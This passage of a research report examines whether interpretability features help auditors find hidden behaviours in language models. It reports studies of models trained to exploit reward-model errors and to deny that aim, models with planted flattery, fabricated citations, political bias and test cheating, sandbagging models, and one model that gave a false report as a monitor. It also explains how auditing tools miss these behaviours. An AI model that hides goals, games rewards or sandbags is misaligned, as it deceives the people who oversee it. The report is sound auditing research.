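An auditor could repeat her whole search on a control dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines on the same data as any new type of autoencoder, with several seeds if possible, and examining the gap on each measure separately. Each of their dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. Larger dictionaries would need much more computation, but still little compared with training the model under audit.

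The control dictionary, whose features are frozen, has to go through the same selection as the real one. If an auditor searched a million learned features for the best match to "evaluation awareness", she should also search a million frozen features and compare the two best matches. Comparing her best match with an average frozen feature would make almost any dictionary look good.

Suppose an auditor repeats her search in 200 control dictionaries and none produces a feature as good as the one she found. She can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of such searches would succeed by chance. If searches in trained dictionaries succeeded 30% of the time, her result would multiply the odds that the feature was learned by at least 20. Nobody is likely to train 200 large dictionaries for one audit, but smaller ones would give a rough estimate of the chance rate.

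An auditor could test whether a feature tracks a concept or a single word by using pairs of passages with nearly the same vocabulary, where only one contains the concept. A request to evaluate a student's essay and a staged scenario about evaluating an essay would make such a pair. A feature that only tracks the word "evaluate" would fire on both. Running the same test on a randomised copy of the model would show how much of the feature's success came from the words alone.

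To support a causal claim, an auditor needs control features that fire about as often and as strongly as the one she cites, and prompts she didn't use to choose that feature. The number of controls limits what she can conclude. If her feature were no different from ten random ones, it would still have the largest effect about 9% of the time. With 99 controls, that falls to 1%. The Sonnet 4.5 audit used ten controls, but all fourteen directions it tested reduced the model's remarks about tests, so chance is a less plausible explanation.

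She should also report how much the effect varies between prompts. None of these controls helps much with an absence claim, which depends on how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present.

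## What auditors conclude from features when the hidden behaviour is known

A feature can pass every control and still mislead an audit if the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers can measure how often this happens by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors, either people or language models, to find it. Such tests began only in 2025, but an earlier study had already measured how well people use the concepts in an explanation, and its results were discouraging.

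### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that two probe datasets produced very different explanations of the same network. They also ran a study with 125 people recruited online. Participants looked at ten photographs and ticked which concepts on a list were present in each. A program turned the ticks into scores for four kinds of scene, and the participant guessed which scene the network had predicted. The list had 8, 16 or 32 concepts, depending on the participant. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

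With 8 concepts, participants recognised 71.7% of those present in a photograph. The share fell to 61.0% with 16 concepts and 56.8% with 32, while the median time per photograph rose from 17 to 46 seconds. With 8 concepts, the scene with the highest score was the network's answer 64.8% of the time, and longer lists did not improve this result. People who had only the example pictures were right 60.0% of the time and took 12 seconds. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference of 4.8 points is smaller than its standard error of about 7, so the concepts may not have helped.

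Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which correct ticks would have produced the network's answer. A participant who made no mistakes would have scored 100%, so the explanations themselves didn't cause the wrong answers. The participants knew little about machine learning, but the researchers doubt that experts would be better at spotting objects in photographs.

A sparse dictionary is much longer than a list of 32 concepts. The group with 32 concepts spent about 1.4 seconds on each, and at that pace an auditor would need ten working weeks to check a million features against a single input. The auditor can skip inactive features, but Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had up to 300 active features on an average token. Checking 300 features would take seven minutes per token, or about 120 hours for a transcript of 1,000 tokens.

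Language models can now do this reading, so time no longer limits it. But a person or a program still has to select the active features that matter, and if a program does this, the auditor never sees the features it discarded.

### A blind audit of one model

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which auditors didn't know what they were looking for. One team of researchers invented 52 errors that might occur in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. One such error was favouring recipes with chocolate, even for omelettes. The team taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about these errors through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited the other five too, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 habits. The team also trained it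 never to admit this aim.

Four other teams then investigated the model. After a period of open-ended work, they were told about one of the model's odd behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the only team without access to the training data failed.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The winning team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the features that became active. One of them was most active on training documents that contained the whole list of reward model errors.

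Anthropic at first took this to mean that the features had exposed knowledge the model was hiding. But the team's sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so an ordinary search engine might have connected them. Anthropic tested this with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Given the same sentence, semantic search found the documents just as well without using the model's activations.

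For the chocolate recipes, however, semantic search with a recipe as the query returned only more recipes. When researchers looked at the features active while the model wrote the recipe, they found some about reward model errors among those about cooking. By switching the reward model features on and off, they found that these features caused the model to add chocolate.

This demonstration is the game's best evidence for features, because the simpler method failed and the researchers knew the right answer. It supports a causal claim as well as a presence claim. But the researchers made it after the game, when they already knew which features would be incriminating. An auditor who saw "reward model errors" among dozens of cooking features might have taken it for noise.

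Anthropic said that the work didn't establish whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice, and advised against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the four teams. The one team that failed didn't have the training data, which is enough to explain its failure. In the winning audit, the feature was useful mainly for finding relevant training data, so an outside auditor without that data would have gained less from it.

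#### Agents that play the same game

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic reported on an agent (a language model that uses tools over many steps) equipped for chat, data analysis and interpretability. It solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

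The pooled figure is lower than it may look. If each run independently has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. If Anthropic pooled more than a handful of runs, the pooling probably failed to pick out some correct answers from the wrong ones.

Anthropic called interpretability tools and semantic search key to winning the game. That fits the human teams' experience, but they audited the same model, which had incriminating documents in its training data. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent's success rates may not carry over to other models.

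### AuditBench

A single model can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of teaching the model to keep it secret.

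Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 made-up documents that described it. To teach secrecy, the researchers collected conversations in which a model confessed and rewrote them without the confession. They trained some models only on the rewritten versions and others with a method called KTO, which also penalised the original confessions and produced more secretive models.

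The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the model under investigation in all thirteen configurations, and in twelve of them it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten predictions, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The auditor did 16 runs for each model in each configuration.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and all three are black-box tools, which use only the model's outputs. In one of them, a second language model writes many text openings, and the audited model continues them outside its usual role as an assistant. The dictionary "provided little benefit" on any type of model. The logit lens, which reads next-word predictions from a middle layer, also helped little.

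In an earlier blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37% for chat alone. They later found that some of the KTO training data contained a user's message in place of the assistant's reply, so they retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

#### What the dictionary tool did

The poor result applies to one way of using features. The researchers ran each model on 50 generic prompts and took the 50 most active features for each token at one layer. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded features that concerned only grammar or formatting, then judged whether the remaining features for each token had a common theme. If they didn't, the tool dropped the token.

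The agent received the resulting list and could not request features for prompts of its own. The winning team in Anthropic's game chose its own prompt, and in the recipe case researchers looked at features while the odd behaviour was happening. A model that favours Russia only in policy discussions may not activate a feature for Russia on generic prompts. The agent also couldn't steer or ablate features. The filter could have discarded useful evidence too, since a single incriminating feature among unrelated ones shares no theme with them.

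The dictionary came from the original Llama model, not the altered versions. Galichin and colleagues' results on fine-tuned models are a reason to expect some features to be active in new situations, where their old descriptions may not fit.

AuditBench is fair evidence that giving an agent a filtered list of features doesn't help much. It is weaker evidence about whether features help an auditor who forms a suspicion, chooses prompts to test it and then suppresses the features she finds. If dictionaries are better for discovery than for action, as Peng, Movva and colleagues argue, the list should have helped somewhat, because the agent didn't know what to look for. The overall result counts against that prediction, at least for this form of the tool.

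#### The case in which features helped

One model had learned from documents to express scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws, and it had the weaker secrecy training. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the dictionary. The list of features included ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared.

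A caption in the blog post attributes this success to a different behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The post's main text and the later paper both make clear that the behaviour was scepticism about regulation. No white-box tool helped with the bias towards Anthropic's researchers.

Other tools also found the scepticism about regulation, and some worked better than features. Runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, succeeded 14 times out of 16. Two of the black-box tools each succeeded in 15 runs.

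This result also calls for caution because the model was one of twelve on which the researchers had tuned their tools, including the threshold for the dictionary's filter. The gap could also be due to luck. If the dictionary made no difference, a gap at least as large as 1 against 8 would occur about 0.8% of the time for one model, and the chance of at least one such gap across 56 models could be as high as one in three. But luck wouldn't explain why the agent was following features about regulation, so the dictionary probably did help in this case.

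#### Why good evidence did not lead to good answers

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent. A language model that knew the planted behaviour read each tool's output and judged whether it would help an auditor find that behaviour. Tools that scored well often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

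Agents often don't use the tools they are given. In two thirds of the runs where a basic text-continuation tool was available, the agent never called it. Agents with a version that generated the text fragments automatically were able to find some behaviours reliably, but agents with the basic version found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

Tools can also mislead agents. One tool steered the model towards honesty, and the steered model often reported faults it didn't have. Agents then investigated these false reports, and their success rate across all models fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Summaries from an automated tester had a similar effect. Agents that read them asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used the questions to check problems the tester had flagged.

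The remaining explanation, which matters most for features, is that it's easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to work out the behaviour from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Its active features included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Anyone who knows about the cheating can see the connection, but the agents saw a feature about programming and asked general questions about puzzles and code.

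That feature's description was accurate, so the usual tests of descriptions would not have flagged a problem. But the description fits many models without the hidden behaviour equally well. Auditors need some idea of how the list would look for a normal model before they can treat any item on it as evidence.

The agents may use tools poorly partly because of their own limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow with more capable agents. A better agent would probably use its tools more often and waste less time on false leads, but a list of features that fits many behaviours equally well would be harder for it to overcome.

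### Reading features after learning the answer

A different game tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some models to do worse on certain tests than they could. The auditors didn't use a dictionary during the game. Afterwards, when everyone knew that the sandbagging models were Cedar and Oak, the researchers examined those models' features to see whether a dictionary would have helped.

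Some of the most active features looked suspicious. These were features for programming errors, hedging and refusal, and they appeared more often than in the original Llama model, whose top features, such as step-by-step reasoning, had more to do with the tasks. Taylor and colleagues say this could be taken as "weak evidence" that a model was knowingly making mistakes or holding back. They remain divided on how much the dictionary would have helped.

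The most detailed example shows how much the interpretation depended on hindsight. A feature described as "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active in Cedar on the tests than on ordinary chat, by a larger margin than in the original model. But the feature wasn't among Cedar's most active, so an auditor reading from the top of the list would have missed it. Part of the difference arose because the feature was unusually inactive on Cedar's ordinary chat, and its activity was only weakly related to how much Cedar was sandbagging. The auditors in the game also had no access to the original model for comparison.

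The original model, which nobody had trained to sandbag, also looked suspicious. Its most active feature on the tests was "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although it hadn't refused anything. This feature wasn't among its twenty most active on ordinary chat. An auditor who expected to find sandbagging could easily have concluded that the model was withholding its abilities.

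Taylor and colleagues suggest steering or ablating the suspicious features to see whether test performance changes. This experiment would be informative for a sandbagging model, because suppressing a feature that holds back performance should raise the score. They didn't run it, so the features they list support at most a claim that those features are present in the model.

### Reports that cite evidence from the wrong case

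An auditor may also reach the right conclusion for reasons unrelated to the features she cites. Yoo (2026) tested for this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* by giving an auditor evidence from a different case.

The auditor was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model. Its task was to identify the issues in a passage from an AI law or policy, such as who has an obligation and what the exceptions are. It received each of 60 passages with a package of evidence and an instruction to cite only entries that directly supported a finding. One package contained key sentences from the passage. Another contained internal evidence from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, that had processed the passage, including descriptions of its active features. A hybrid package combined the two. In a shuffled package, the internal evidence came from another passage, and nobody told the auditor this.

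Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better in every column except the last, which measures overreading the internal evidence or relying on irrelevant entries.

| Evidence package | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
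| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled internal evidence | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Relevance made practically no difference to whether the auditor cited a feature. It made 9.65 citations per report with the shuffled package and 10.13 with the correct internal evidence. It cited 95.9% of the feature entries when they came from the wrong passage and 93.2% when they came from the right one.

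Of the 60 shuffled reports, 39 had largely correct conclusions but cited irrelevant evidence. Only three of these 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. Every shuffled report got the worst possible score for misuse (an average of 5.00), so 39 is simply the number of reports that were mostly right about the passage.

The auditor's conclusions could be right because it had the passage and could ignore the features when reasoning, then cite them in its report. An audit for hidden behaviours has transcripts instead of such a passage. An auditor could form a view of a model from its transcripts and then add whichever features seem to support that view. Someone who checked only whether the conclusion was plausible wouldn't notice.

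This result comes from a small auditor model with an unusual task, so it may be weak evidence about human experts or stronger models. But the shuffled control would work in any audit. Researchers could give an auditor the right transcripts with features from a different model and check whether the auditor's conclusion or confidence changed. If neither did, the features weren't contributing to the argument.

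The hybrid package scored highest for usefulness, which is some evidence that features can help when the auditor also has something more direct to rely on. But it contained about 23 entries, compared with about 3 in the package of key sentences, so the extra material could explain the difference.

### What planted behaviours show about natural ones

To measure whether an audit succeeded, researchers need to know the right answer, and the easiest way to know it is to plant the behaviour themselves. But planting leaves its own traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. An auditor may therefore be detecting the fine-tuning rather than the behaviour.

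The results suggest that an auditing tool can succeed by getting a model to repeat its training text. Asking a model to continue text fragments worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, succeeding 86.6% of the time on those with the weaker secrecy training. The documents described the models' own behaviour, so continuing a fragment gave the models a chance to repeat what they had read. In Anthropic's game, too, the answer was written out in a small part of the training data. A behaviour that emerged gradually from millions of ordinary training examples would not be written out in this way.

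How researchers planted the behaviour mattered more than which tool the agent had. Averaged over all tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with KTO. This 29-point difference, for the same 14 behaviours, is larger than the best tool's 22.5-point improvement on chat alone. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group is most like a future model with a fault that arose naturally.

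Natural behaviours could also be easier to find, since all 56 of these models were trained to hide a specific fault and most models aren't. So neither success nor failure on planted behaviours proves how a tool would perform on natural ones.

#### A test on natural behaviours

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected unexpected behaviours of unmodified models, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story, instead of planting behaviours. For each behaviour, an agent proposed edits to the prompt and measured, over 30 responses per prompt, whether they changed how often the behaviour occurred. In one case, a model had made a coding error because two parameters had misleading names.

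Karvonen and colleagues tested agents against a known answer without planting a behaviour. They couldn't be sure of the full cause of a behaviour, but they knew how it responded when they edited the prompt. They gave agents the original transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Some agents could also use a sparse dictionary, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which were chosen because each had helped in earlier auditing games with fine-tuned models.

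None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone. The result held for two audited models and for predictors from three model families, and attempts to get the agents to use the tools better did not change it. The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than AuditBench's agent, so a weak auditor is a less likely explanation here.

The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could already see both in the transcript. The outputs almost never linked the two as cause and effect, so the agent had to guess the connection from their appearing together. Sometimes a tool helped, as when a natural language autoencoder described how the model had interpreted the misleading parameter names. In other cases the output missed the cause or pointed to a wrong one, which cancelled out the gains.

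The task changed along with the kind of behaviour, so the results don't show that the tools work on planted behaviours and fail on natural ones. One task was to find an unknown behaviour, and the other was to predict what an edit to a prompt would do. Features could be useful for one and useless for the other. A clean comparison would give agents the prediction task on both planted and natural behaviours.

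Karvonen and colleagues point out that these behaviours are simpler than the ones in Anthropic's system cards, where a model might write code to fool a grader. More sophisticated behaviours may have clearer representations. System cards also often include claims about what a model believed, which this test doesn't measure directly, but such claims usually imply something about what caused the behaviour. For example, an auditor who is reassured that a model regarded a forbidden shortcut as legitimate is assuming that the model wouldn't have taken it otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues think causal claims based on reading activations should be treated as only suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

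They also note that most case studies in system cards don't include what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the features added. Making it requires only a second reader who doesn't see the features.

### Clean models

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor reports one in a model that has none. Its scoring doesn't discourage false predictions either, because the agent makes ten predictions and needs only one to be right, so a successful run may include nine false ones. Some of those nine may be true, however, because AuditBench leaves the original model's quirks in place.

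None of these studies reports a false-positive rate for feature-based audits, and no such figure seems to have been published elsewhere. The nearest evidence is that Taylor and colleagues found a prominent feature for refusing unethical requests in an unmodified model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an auditor assessed five models, two of them benign, using transcripts from automated tests rather than features. The auditor put the chance of sabotage below 50% for both benign models, though each raised some red flags. One had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Even a method that falsely accused 77% of clean models would accuse neither of two about 5% of the time, so this result is very weak evidence about the true rate of false accusations.

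The false-positive rate matters because serious hidden behaviours are presumably rare. Suppose that one model in 20 has one, and that an audit detects it half the time. If the audit also accuses 20% of clean models, the chance that an accused model is guilty is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 12\%.$$

If it accuses only 2% of clean models, the chance is about 57%. The same accusation, based on the same features, could therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on how often clean models are accused, which nobody has measured.

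Researchers could start to measure how often an auditor falsely accuses a clean model by running AuditBench's agent on the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B with the same dictionary, and asking it to accuse a model only when it is confident. They would need many clean models for a useful estimate, preferably including some with harmless fine-tuning, so that an agent couldn't succeed just by detecting that a model had been altered.
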